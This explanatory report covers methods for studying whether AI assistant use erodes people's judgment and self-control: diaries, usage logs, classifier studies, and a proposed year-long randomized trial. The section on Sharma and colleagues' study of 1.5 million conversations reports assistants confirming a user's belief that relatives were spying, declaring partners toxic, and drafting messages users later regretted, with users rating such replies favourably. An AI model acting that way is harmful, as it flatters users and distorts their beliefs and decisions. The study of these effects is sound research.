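People are most likely to ignore a prompt when they are busy, tired or absorbed, which is also when self-control may be weakest. Suppose half of a man's evenings are hectic. He talks to his companion for longer than he planned on 60% of hectic evenings and 20% of calm ones, or 40% overall. If he answers every prompt on calm evenings but only half of them on hectic ones, his answers will give a rate of 33%. If he later answers only a quarter of the prompts on hectic evenings, the measured rate will fall to 28% even though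 his behaviour hasn't changed.

A high response rate doesn't guarantee reliable data. Li and colleagues had 98% of the possible reports after excluding students who didn't complete enough of them. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction*, some people kept their diaries irregularly, which made the data less consistent. Zech and colleagues warn that people with poorer working memory may skip more of the tasks that measure it.

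Scheduled prompts miss some moments. If the last prompt comes at 10 p.m., a man who talks to his AI companion until 2 a.m. won't be asked about the hours after that prompt. A question the next morning would cover them, as would a prompt when he closes the app.

### When the questions change the behaviour

Asking someone five times a day whether he meant to stop talking to his AI companion also reminds him to stop. If he cuts down as a result, the study will underestimate how hard he normally finds it to stop. His old habits may return when the study's reminders end.

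Participants may also learn that admitting to a desire brings up three more questions. By the second week, some will answer "no" to save time, so their temptations will seem to fade. Researchers can check for both problems by randomly giving some people far fewer prompts and comparing the two groups' recorded AI use. They can also ask the same number of questions regardless of the first answer.

### What came first that day?

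Comparing a person with themselves over time controls for stable differences between people, such as age and personality, but not for the events of a particular day. For example, someone may turn to an AI assistant because they slept badly and can't concentrate. If they then report giving up easily, their AI use will appear to have weakened their persistence, even though tiredness caused both.

Resisting desires earlier in the day can have the same effect. Hofmann and colleagues found that people resisted desires less successfully when they had already resisted several that day, although the result was only just statistically significant. Someone who avoids AI all morning may give in after lunch and then also fail to resist the news, without the first lapse causing the second.

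Researchers can test whether AI use reported at one survey prompt predicts self-control at the next, which helps establish which came first. They can also test the opposite direction, as *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* did for phone use and well-being. But tiredness lasts longer than the gap between two prompts, so it could affect both AI use and later self-control. A firmer test would randomly choose the days on which each person may use AI.

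### Two weeks is too short for slow decline

If a year of heavy AI use lowered someone's self-control by 0.3 standard deviations at a steady pace, the decline over a 14-day study would be about 0.01 standard deviations. As in a panel, any decline before the study would count as part of the person's usual level.

Repeating the same week of questions every few months would reveal a slow decline, especially in a group average, as long as people don't change what they count as doing the work themselves.

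## What can usage logs show?

A usage log is a record of what a person did with an AI system. It can cover years without interrupting anyone, and it avoids two problems with questions sent to people's phones: the answers may not be honest, and people may change what they count as doing the work themselves. But a log misses whatever happens away from the screen, and a company usually controls it.

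### One morning in a log

Suppose the housing charity analyst lets researchers record her screen as well as her chats.

| Time | What the log records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9:12 | She uploads four reports and asks for a two-page briefing | Has she read them? |
| 9:14 | She pastes 640 words into her document | Could she have written them? |
| 9:31 | She corrects one rent figure | Did she check the others on paper? |
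| 9:40 | She types that she will write the rest herself | Did she mean it? |
| 9:52 | She asks for a conclusion | Was she stuck, tired or in a hurry? |

The assistant's company would have only her messages and uploads, because she pastes and edits in her word processor. *RelianceScope* (2026) describes a system that records both the chat and the editing. Students wrote code with a chatbot available while the system saved their messages, the time they spent on each stage, and a copy of the code three seconds after each change. It added an entry whenever a single edit exceeded two characters, a likely sign of pasting.

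People still had to interpret these records. Raters agreed 84% of the time about how a student had sought help, but only 72% of the time about what the student did with the response. The typing records also could not replace the tests students took before and after the activity.

Logs can capture some failures of self-control. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which people promised to stop asking for reassurance and then asked again. But logs can show such failures only if people tell the AI what they intend.

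### Who keeps the log?

| Source | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Conversations on its own product, for millions of people | Other assistants, and most facts about the users |
| University or employer | Use of the assistant it provides | Private use of other chatbots |
| Donated history | The full text of one person's chats | People who won't donate |
| Browser tracking | Visits to many different AI sites | Phone apps and unregistered devices |

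Universities can collect large logs without help from an AI company. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) uses log data on 77,543 people at a distance university, and notes that most earlier research on students' chatbot use relied on small samples and self-reports. Universities also have exam results, which AI companies don't have.

Donated histories give researchers the most detail about each person. European data protection law lets people request their own data from a platform, which they can then give to researchers. ODISSEI describes a project in which 15 humanities students donated their ChatGPT conversations and filled in a short survey. A larger group of 326 people shared their records in the ChatGPT deactivation trial. But people embarrassed by their conversations with a companion have good reason to refuse.

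Browser tracking covers several AI products at once. For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), Pew Research Center studied the browsing of American adults who had installed tracking software on their personal devices. Pew warns that the data leave out apps and may miss work computers. Of 1,254 people who had answered a survey in 2023, 1,102 were still in the tracking panel in March 2025, 992 of those agreed to share individual data, and 900 were active that month. About a tenth of the remaining members refused to share their data, but everyone had already agreed to join a panel that tracks browsing, so the people most concerned about privacy were probably never in it.

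### Do people know how much they use?

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that measured people's use of phones, social media and other digital media both by asking them and by recording it. Across 66 comparisons, self-reported and recorded use correlated at 0.38 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.42).

A study of AI users that relied on equally poor self-reports would lose most of its statistical power. If logs measured use perfectly and heavier use truly correlated with decline at 0.30, the study would on average find a correlation of 0.30 × 0.38, or about 0.11. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 600 people, compared with 85 for a correlation of 0.30.

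That calculation assumes the errors are random, but they may not be. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which people's accuracy depended on their well-being. If lonely people overestimate their use more than others do, a survey will show a link between heavy use and loneliness even if the two are unrelated.

Researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount, either. Parry and colleagues also compared the average self-report with the average log in 49 cases. The self-report was too high in 23, too low in 23, and within 5% of the log in only three.

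Questionnaires about problematic use agreed with logs even less, at 0.25. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because these questionnaires measure loss of control, and someone can use a phone for six hours a day exactly as they planned. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) therefore uses logs to measure people's behaviour on TikTok and surveys to measure how they feel about their use, which researchers need to know to identify addiction.

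Logs also contain errors. Parry and colleagues note that some tracking tools count an app running in the background as active use, so memory errors don't fully explain the low correlations between self-reported and logged use.

The same caution applies to a newer comparison of recorded and self-reported AI use. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes the study, in which Emily McKinley and colleagues examined people's browsing histories. According to beSpacific's *AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats*, the histories covered 90 days of Chrome use on a desktop computer, and recorded AI use correlated with self-reported use at 0.33. Someone who mostly used ChatGPT on a phone would have looked like a light user in those histories, even if they reported their use accurately.

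*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared donated logs with survey answers and found that self-reports gave a workable picture of how much people use ChatGPT, though they tended to miss short exchanges. But the thesis compared whole groups, and a group's average can be right even if half its members guess far too high and half far too low.

People may also have a reason to hide their use. Xu and Malkin asked survey-takers whether they had used AI to complete the survey, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 39% admitted it, about half the share whose responses showed signs of AI use. On Prolific, nobody admitted it, although copy-and-paste records suggested AI use in some responses.

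### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the largest search of a company's logs for harm to users' judgment. They checked 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of distortion. Some of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

| Kind | Example of a worrying conversation |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms that a user's relatives are spying on them |
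| Value judgments | It declares a user's partner toxic, and the user accepts the verdict |
| Actions | It writes a breakup message, and the user sends it word for word |

A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated the severity of each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four risk factors, including emotional attachment and dependence on the assistant.

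About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential to distort beliefs. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

These ratings measure potential harm, so a conversation could count as severe even if the user closed the window and forgot about it. The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found evidence that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The second group included people who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

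Sharma and colleagues think these two figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a decision won't return to the same chat to mention it. That is likely, but false positives would inflate the figures, and the team had only a handful of real examples to test this part of the method on.

The study also looked at each conversation separately, so someone who asks once whether a friend is angry with her looks the same as someone who asks every night for a year. It examined what happened in conversations, not people's abilities, so it can't show whether anyone's judgment got worse.

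### How good were the ratings?

To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe".

The team also ran the full ratings on 5,000 conversations to see what the small model would have discarded. It would have discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion. Users had chosen to rate the conversations in this test, and the small model kept 22% of them. It kept only 7% of the main data, so it may have missed a different share of the distorted conversations there.

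The bigger difficulty is false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). For 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Cleared | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

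Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, so a company that contacted every flagged user would be wrong about 92% of the time. A researcher who counted every alarm as a case of harm would report harm in 1.1% of conversations, eleven times the true rate.

In principle, researchers can correct the count:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, the right answer. But if the researchers thought the false alarm rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, they would get 0.0004, less than half the true rate. Someone would have to read about 150,000 harmless conversations to measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points.

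The classifier in the Claude study must have correctly left unflagged much more than 99% of the conversations without severe distortion of beliefs, because it flagged only 0.076% of all conversations. But that is only about 1,140 conversations, and even a tiny false alarm rate could account for many of them. The check of 50 conversations can't show how many, because the team deliberately included many severe cases, and false alarms are a smaller share of all alarms when real cases are common.

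One person could read a random 200 of the 1,140 in perhaps a week or two and estimate what share were right, to within about seven percentage points. The obstacle is privacy, since the team let only software read these conversations.

### Why did users approve, and why did the rate rise?

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted in ways they seemed to regret.

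The pattern was similar across topics, which is evidence against the idea that people simply rate personal conversations more kindly than failed attempts at coding. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The finding therefore doesn't establish that people prefer advice that distorts their judgment, though it is a good reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of safety.

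Among these rated conversations, worrying ones became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rate rose gradually over several months. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started giving feedback.

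Better models could even have caused the rise by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month and 30 of them are worrying. If improvements remove 400 complaints about basic mistakes, the same 30 rise from 3% to 5% of rated conversations.

The team used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them for longer than unrated ones. Following ordinary users for a year would have been more informative, but the data needed for that no longer existed.

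### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Another company study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), did follow individual users. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection toward the chatbot, or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

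The team focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Of about 6,000 such users, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group almost completely.

The team also had 4,076 survey responses and could match about 400 of them to classifier results. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. This supports the classifiers, although people who answer a pop-up survey may not resemble those who close it.

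Over periods of up to three months, the signs mostly stayed level or became less frequent, though a minority of users showed more of them. The decline may not reflect a change in habits. People entered the heavy-use group on a day when they were among the top 1,000 users of voice mode, which was probably an unusual day for many of them. If someone talks most on their worst days, their later conversations will tend to look calmer anyway. Phang and colleagues also say they couldn't tell whether an increase came from the chatbot or from events in the person's life.

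Their comparison of voice with text shows how badly logs can mislead about causes. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers for emotional signs flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. But the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional signs. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so the logs alone could suggest that talking aloud makes people emotional even if it doesn't.

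Longer conversations can also create false patterns. In the trial, a conversation counted as positive if any message triggered the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users would then look more emotional just because they talk for longer. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this bias.

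OpenAI has since published figures on what people use ChatGPT for. A language model sorted nearly a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, and researchers checked its classifications against human ones (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Personal messages rose from half of the total to nearly three-quarters in a year. According to The Independent, about 14% of messages were for "expressing", which includes self-reflection, and this share was growing. That category is far too broad to measure dependence, since it would include someone who writes only three lines about their day.

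### How much of the work went to the AI?

Counting messages doesn't reveal how much work someone handed over. *Offloading Score* proposes a way to estimate it from a recording of the screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model divides the recording into steps and picks out the ones the person did with AI. For each of those, it writes out the steps an average person would have needed to get the same result alone. The score is

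offloading score = (m − n) / m

where n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without AI.

Suppose the analyst finishes a briefing in six steps, four alone and two with the assistant. The model estimates that the two assisted steps would have taken six without the assistant. The whole briefing would then have taken ten steps, so her score is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4.

The team tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

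| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The score passed, but comparing it with self-reports isn't quite a fair test. The mental load questions are about how demanding a task felt, and someone who delegates a lot under a tight deadline may find the work just as demanding as someone who delegates little with time to spare. It would be better to ask the developers how much of the work they had delegated.

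Both groups also averaged about the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 and 18. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the model replaced each of these with about eight steps for the one-hour group and five for the four-hour group. This difference may well be real, because the one-hour group reused AI output directly more often. But it makes much of the result depend on the model's predictions of work that nobody did. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these predictions plausible.

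The guesses describe an average person, so an expert and a beginner who make the same request get the same credit. The formula also gives every step equal weight, so deciding which evidence belongs in a briefing counts no more than formatting a table.

The link between offloading and understanding was weak. After the task, the developers answered ten questions about how their own program worked. Their results correlated with the offloading score at −0.145, and with 40 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.17. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the team left out 11 people who had offloaded a good deal and still understood their code. Some of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so they may really differ from the other developers. But the team identified the group after seeing the results, and removing people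 who don't fit a pattern always makes it stronger.

### Privacy and outside access

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. To protect their privacy, Phang and colleagues kept only the classifiers' labels, and Sharma and colleagues worked from a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's study of nearly a million messages used software to remove personal information before a model sorted the messages, and no human read them.

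These precautions make mistakes harder to find. While developing their method, Sharma and colleagues noticed that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. Donated histories allow closer reading, but a donor's consent doesn't cover the other people discussed in them, such as a sister she quarrelled with.

Companies also decide which questions to ask of their data, how long to keep it and what to publish. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published unflattering results about their products, which is some reason to trust them. But outsiders can't repeat the analyses or learn about studies a company chose not to release. The data also lack basic facts about users. Phang and colleagues couldn't adjust for people's gender or their earlier experience with AI, because ChatGPT didn't collect that information.

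Both teams released their classifier instructions, so other researchers can apply them to donated histories and other companies to their own products. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ between companies because their assistants behave differently and attract different people.

A company could go further and run outside researchers' classifiers on its conversations, returning only the counts. To measure false alarms, the researchers would still need some conversations that people could read, which users could volunteer. Phang and colleagues already think companies should ask users to opt in before including them in any experiment on emotional well-being.

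## What study could detect lasting harm?

Detecting lasting harm would take a randomized trial that runs for about a year and then has everyone stop using AI for a few weeks. Researchers would use logs to track what people did with AI during the year, and supervised tests to measure what they could still do without it. The trial would recruit adults who already use an AI assistant most days, so it would test whether another year of the same habits is worse than a year of different ones. It couldn't measure the effects of their earlier use, except where they regained lost abilities by cutting down.

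### Three groups

Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would use AI as usual, and the second would use it about half as much. The third could use it as much as they liked, but before giving an answer, their assistant would ask them to try each problem themselves and would offer hints.

The second group cuts down instead of stopping because few people would give up AI for a year, and those who would are probably unusual. Zhao and colleagues, who paid ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks, doubt that complete abstention is practical or desirable, given how useful AI is. A daily limit or a short delay before each answer might reduce use enough. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles used a simulated assistant more when each request cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse after the assistant was removed,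 but the help may not have been the cause, because they had chosen to ask for it.

The hints group would show whether it matters how people use AI, as well as how much. Ru argues that once AI is part of people's routine, comparing it with no AI isn't always the most informative test. Ru also describes a study in which six whole classes of students either used AI without restrictions or had both limits on what they could delegate and compulsory reflection. In the unrestricted classes, students who handed over more of their ideas and reasoning did worse working alone in week 8. This design is one to avoid, because with only six classes and two changes made at once, the study can't establish what caused the difference.

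The year-long trial should assign people to assistants individually, and the hints assistant should use the same model as everyone else's and differ only in when it gives answers. Some people will open another chatbot to get answers sooner. The trial would need to record both how often people take ready-made answers and how well they later do alone, as *Designing Against Deskilling* did with learners.

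All three groups should install the same logging software and receive the same pay, since unequal bonuses may explain why dropout differed so much in the ChatGPT deactivation trial. Zhao and colleagues also sorted people by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomized within each category, which keeps the heaviest users from ending up mostly in one study group by chance.

Hints make little sense for AI companions, so a parallel trial could give its third group a companion that ends the conversation at a time the user has set.

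### A year of use and a month without

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before the start | Three sessions of unaided tests; people list the skills they want to keep |
| Start | Random assignment |
| Every three months | One week of questions by phone; a short questionnaire for someone who knows the user |
| Month 4 | A lesson on a subject new to everyone |
| End of month 12 | Everyone stops using AI and takes the full tests that day |
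| Two weeks later | Full tests again, followed by practice sessions |
| Four weeks later | Final tests |

Three baseline sessions let people get most of their practice with the tests before the groups separate. They also make the baseline more precise. If scores from any two sessions, including the final one, correlate at 0.7, the average of the three baseline scores correlates with the final score at 0.78. The trial then needs about a quarter fewer people than it would with one baseline session.

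The study includes a month without AI because a low score on the first day could reflect only annoyance at losing the assistant. Two weeks of ordinary work without the assistant should remove that annoyance. The practice sessions then show how quickly people regain a skill that is only rusty.

A gap that remains after four weeks could still close after six months, so the trial could only show harm that lasts at least four weeks. Fewer people would comply with a longer break, and some people in the deactivation trial couldn't manage even two weeks.

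### What to measure

The main test should measure a skill that people often hand to AI. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the most common uses were practical guidance (29%), looking for information (24%) and writing (24%). Participants could therefore read several documents that disagree and write a one-page summary. Researchers could plant errors in the documents and count how many each participant catches. Raters who don't know which group each participant was in could grade the writing.

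In a transfer task, people apply the same judgment to something they haven't practised, such as finding the weak points in a recorded debate. Someone who has lost only their skill at drafting should do as well on it as before. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, invites staged studies of this kind in a call for research proposals, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026). Researchers would first test for an effect in one subject, then test whether it carries over to new situations.

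On both tasks, people would also state how likely particular claims are to be true, so researchers can score their confidence as well as their accuracy.

To measure self-control, the phone questions would cover whether people wanted to use AI, had meant not to, tried to resist and gave in. A colleague, partner or friend would also answer concrete questions, such as how often the person had missed a deadline in the last two weeks. In the French school study, teachers' ratings predicted pupils' discipline much better than the pupils' own answers did.

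The logs would record how much AI each person used, which model, and for what. They shouldn't be used to measure harm because, as Ru points out, someone may accept an answer after checking it carefully or without thinking. Ru also recommends measuring lost practice separately from later ability. The trial should therefore count the hours people spend working unaided, then test whether those who practised less got worse.

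Someone has to supervise the tests, in person or by live video, because people who depend on AI may use it secretly. Each session also needs a different set of questions of equal difficulty (a parallel form). Participants should get these sets in random order so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a decline in ability.

### Combining several tests

Any single test can mislead. Someone may do badly on the debate because the topic bores them, or well on the documents because they once worked in housing. A shared-factor model treats each score as a mixture:

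test score = loading × shared ability + whatever is peculiar to that test + random error

The loading is how strongly the test reflects the shared ability, which the model estimates from what the tests have in common.

Suppose four tests of judgment each have a loading of 0.7 on the ability they share, and a year of AI use lowers that ability by 0.20 standard deviations. Scores on each test alone would drop by only 0.14 standard deviations, and detecting that takes twice as many people as detecting a drop of 0.20. The average of all four would drop by 0.18, which takes only about a quarter more people to detect than a drop of 0.20.

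But combining tests can also hide harm. If AI use lowered scores on one of the four tests by 0.20, the average would fall by only 0.06, so the researchers should report each test as well. The combined tests also need to have something in common, and the Stroop and flanker tasks have very little. The researchers should use separate factors for judgment and self-control.

A large American panel already uses a score of this kind. *An online population-representative longitudinal cognitive dataset from the Understanding America Study* (Gatz, Darling and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that has tested 21,526 adults online and invites them back every two years. One score combines word recall with repeated subtraction to estimate the probability of cognitive impairment. The separate tests are moderately stable at best, with intraclass correlations between 0.38 and 0.54, but people with a higher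 estimated probability were more likely to say that a doctor had diagnosed them with dementia.

### How many people?

With a baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the final score, the usual power formula gives the number of people who must finish in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations:

2 × 7.84 × (1 − 0.7²) / 0.20² = 200

If 20% drop out, the trial has to recruit 200/0.8, or 250.

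| Difference to detect | Finishing, per group | Recruited, per group | Recruited, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 200 | 250 | 750 |
| 0.10 SD | 800 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Comparing two groups with the usual-use group makes a false positive more likely than comparing only one. Correcting for this raises the required sample sizes by about a fifth.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for some tests. Gatz and colleagues found that scores taken about two years apart had ICCs of 0.77 for numeracy, 0.75 for completing number series and 0.69 for verbal analogies. The four scores from a stopping and switching task had ICCs of only 0.36 to 0.53. Numeracy and number series scores hardly vary with age, so age differences don't explain their stability. Education could explain some of it, since people with a master's degree scored more than a standard deviation higher on numeracy than people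 with no education beyond high school. A trial that recruited mostly graduates would have a narrower range of scores and probably a lower correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial would need about 370 people per group, compared with 250 at 0.7.

The second fraction experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found a difference of about 0.20 after 15 minutes. Nobody knows whether a year would produce more or less. The trial compares usual use with half as much use, so if a year of usual use causes a difference of 0.20 compared with no AI, and the harm is proportional to use, the two groups will differ by only 0.10. The trial with 3,000 people is therefore the one to aim for. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect a difference of 0.3.

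### How to show that there is no meaningful harm

If the groups don't differ significantly, AI may be harmless or the trial may be too small. An equivalence test can tell these apart. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, for example 0.20 standard deviations. They can then conclude that there is no meaningful effect if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20. (This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.)

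With 200 people finishing in each group, the 90% interval extends about 0.12 on either side of the estimate. Negative numbers mean the usual-use group did worse.

| Measured difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 | No meaningful harm |
| −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.02 | Undecided |
| −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.06 | Harm, but of uncertain size |

If AI has no effect, the trial needs about 270 recruits per group for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 0.20 in either direction, and about 1,100 per group for the same chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.10.

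Researchers should choose the limit based on what a loss would mean in practice. If the number of planted errors people miss per summary has a standard deviation of two, a drop in performance of 0.20 standard deviations means two extra missed errors in every five summaries. An employer might well care about that, in which case a limit of 0.20 is too large.

Poor compliance makes equivalence easier to show, because if the reduced-use group keeps using AI as before, the groups will score alike however harmful AI is. The researchers should therefore also decide in advance how much the groups' logged use must differ for a finding of "no meaningful harm" to count.

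The trial must also be able to detect improvement, because AI might teach people things. EEF wants the studies it funds to collect both positive and negative outcomes. Test scores need room to rise as well as fall. On the Understanding America Study's subtraction test, for example, people average 4.4 out of 5, so most have little room to improve. Researchers should also ask participants' colleagues and partners about improvements, and use two-sided statistical tests.

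### What would each pattern of results mean?

To separate ability from effort, researchers would pay participants a bonus for right answers on part of each test. The table shows how the usual-use group might compare with the reduced-use group under four explanations.

| Explanation | First day without AI | With a bonus | After four weeks, including practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Worse at things they could do before | Still worse | Still worse, though perhaps by less |
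| Lower effort | Worse, with more skipped questions | Little or no difference | Probably no difference |
| Missed learning | Worse only on material first taught during the year | Still worse | Catch up once someone teaches them the material |
| Sensible delegation | Worse only at skills they had been willing to let go | Still worse at those | May still be worse at those, but as good on the transfer task and at judging AI output |

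Lost ability and sensible delegation can look the same on a test. To distinguish them, the researchers ask participants before the trial which skills they want to keep. If the housing charity analyst lists drafting and gets worse at it, she has lost something she valued. If she doesn't list it, and can still tell a good briefing from a bad one, delegating it may have been reasonable. The researchers should ask again at the end, because a year with an assistant could also change which skills people say they want to keep.

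A gap on the first day could mean that the usual-use group got worse or that the reduced-use group got better. Comparing each group with its own baseline would help tell which, although practice on the tests and other events during the year make that comparison less reliable. Either way, the trial would show that usual use leaves people less able on their own than reduced use would.

Real results will probably mix these patterns, and telling them apart takes more participants than detecting a gap. If first-day and final scores correlate at 0.8, showing that a gap has shrunk by 0.10 takes about 630 people finishing in each group. With 200 per group, the trial could detect a loss of 0.20, but it could reliably detect recovery only if the gap shrank by at least about 0.18, which is almost all of that loss.

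### A cheaper version

Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to stop. Paying everyone that much for a year would cost $2,080 per person, which is nearly $1.6 million for 750 people and $6.2 million for 3,000, not counting the tests. People might accept less for cutting down than for stopping, but the trial would still be expensive.

Shortening the study is a poor way to save money. If harm builds up steadily to 0.20 over a year, it would be only 0.05 after three months, and detecting that would take about 4,000 people per group.

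It would be better to keep the full year but drop the hints group, the phone questions and most of the tests. Two groups of 250, one with usual AI use and one with reduced use, could do the summary and transfer tasks at the start, at the end of the year and after the month without AI. That design could still detect a lasting difference of 0.20 between the groups, but would provide less evidence about its cause.

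Recruiting from an existing panel would save more. Members of the Understanding America Study complete surveys once or twice a month, and since 2014 the panel has given one of its tests six times and several others five times. A trial within the panel would start with years of scores for many people, including some scores from before ChatGPT existed.

*Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences* describes a survey that asked 9,936 panel members how often and why they used chat-based AI tools, following a smaller survey in March 2023. Researchers could now link those answers to members' test scores at almost no cost and compare how heavy and light users' scores have changed. The result would be suggestive at best, because heavy users differ from light ones in other ways. The tests are also online and unsupervised, so a heavy user could paste a number series into a chatbot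 and appear to have improved. Timed tests of matching figures are harder to cheat on, but they are less closely related to judgment.

### Risks to participants

The trial adds little risk for the usual-use group, who would carry on as before, but the reduced-use group could fall behind at work. People who rely on AI because of a disability shouldn't have to cut down. Everyone should be able to suspend the limit in an emergency, and the study should log each suspension.

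Companion users need more protection because someone isolated or suicidal could be harmed if a companion suddenly disappears. The researchers should screen for isolation and suicide risk, reduce use gradually and provide a person to call. An independent committee should review the results halfway through and be able to stop the trial.

The researchers should also be careful about telling participants their own results. Even a good test is too imprecise to show a modest change in one person, and a participant who hears that her judgment has declined may believe it even if it hasn't.

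### Children

Missed learning could harm children more than adults, because children are still acquiring the skills that AI could replace. But a trial shouldn't assign them to use more AI than they otherwise would, or include them in the adult study with a parent's signature as the only safeguard.

EEF expects to spend up to £2.5 million on several projects, including randomized trials, and the first findings should appear in 2027, according to its *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. It will study pupils aged 13 to 15 in England, partly because they are old enough to consent to online services. It warns that long studies would be harder with 15- and 16-year-olds in their final exam year. EEF asks for immediate, medium-term and long-term outcomes, but accepts that perfect control is unrealistic when pupils also use AI at home.

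Schools may find it easier to assign whole classes than individual pupils, but classmates resemble one another, so each adds less information. If classes have 25 pupils and differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in scores, a trial needs 3.4 times as many pupils, or 850 per group instead of 250.

For younger children, researchers will have to rely mainly on cohort studies. *The AI Century Study* describes plans by the American Institutes for Research (AIR) to follow children and their families for a hundred years, using surveys, interviews and records of education, work and health. AIR says the study won't alter anyone's AI use. The study could reveal slow changes that no trial would last long enough to detect, but researchers will struggle to show that AI caused them.

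The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study is already running, so it could help sooner than a new cohort. By its five-year follow-up, it was using software to record phone and app use, according to the *ABCD Youth Protocol Summary* (2023). These records could show when teenagers took up chatbot apps, and the study has measured the same teenagers since childhood. A researcher interviewed by Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) wants to combine recorded behaviour with self-reports to find out whether vulnerable young people seek out AI or whether AI adds to their problems.

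### Who should run it?

Universities or independent institutes should run the trial, because AI companies have a stake in the result. The companies should supply logs and the version of the assistant that gives hints. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that randomized studies of how AI affects human performance increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI.

The contract should give the researchers the right to publish whatever they find. The researchers should register the outcomes, the equivalence limit and the analysis before recruiting anyone. EEF plans to publish a peer-reviewed study plan for each project and may appoint an independent advisory board to help manage conflicts of interest.

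Companies may not cooperate voluntarily. A report for Virginia's legislature, *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, concludes that companies haven't shown enough commitment to confirming safety on their own. It recommends legislation to narrow the gap between what companies know and what independent researchers can find out. Until such laws exist, researchers can collect logs through participants' devices and donated histories, though these will miss some use.

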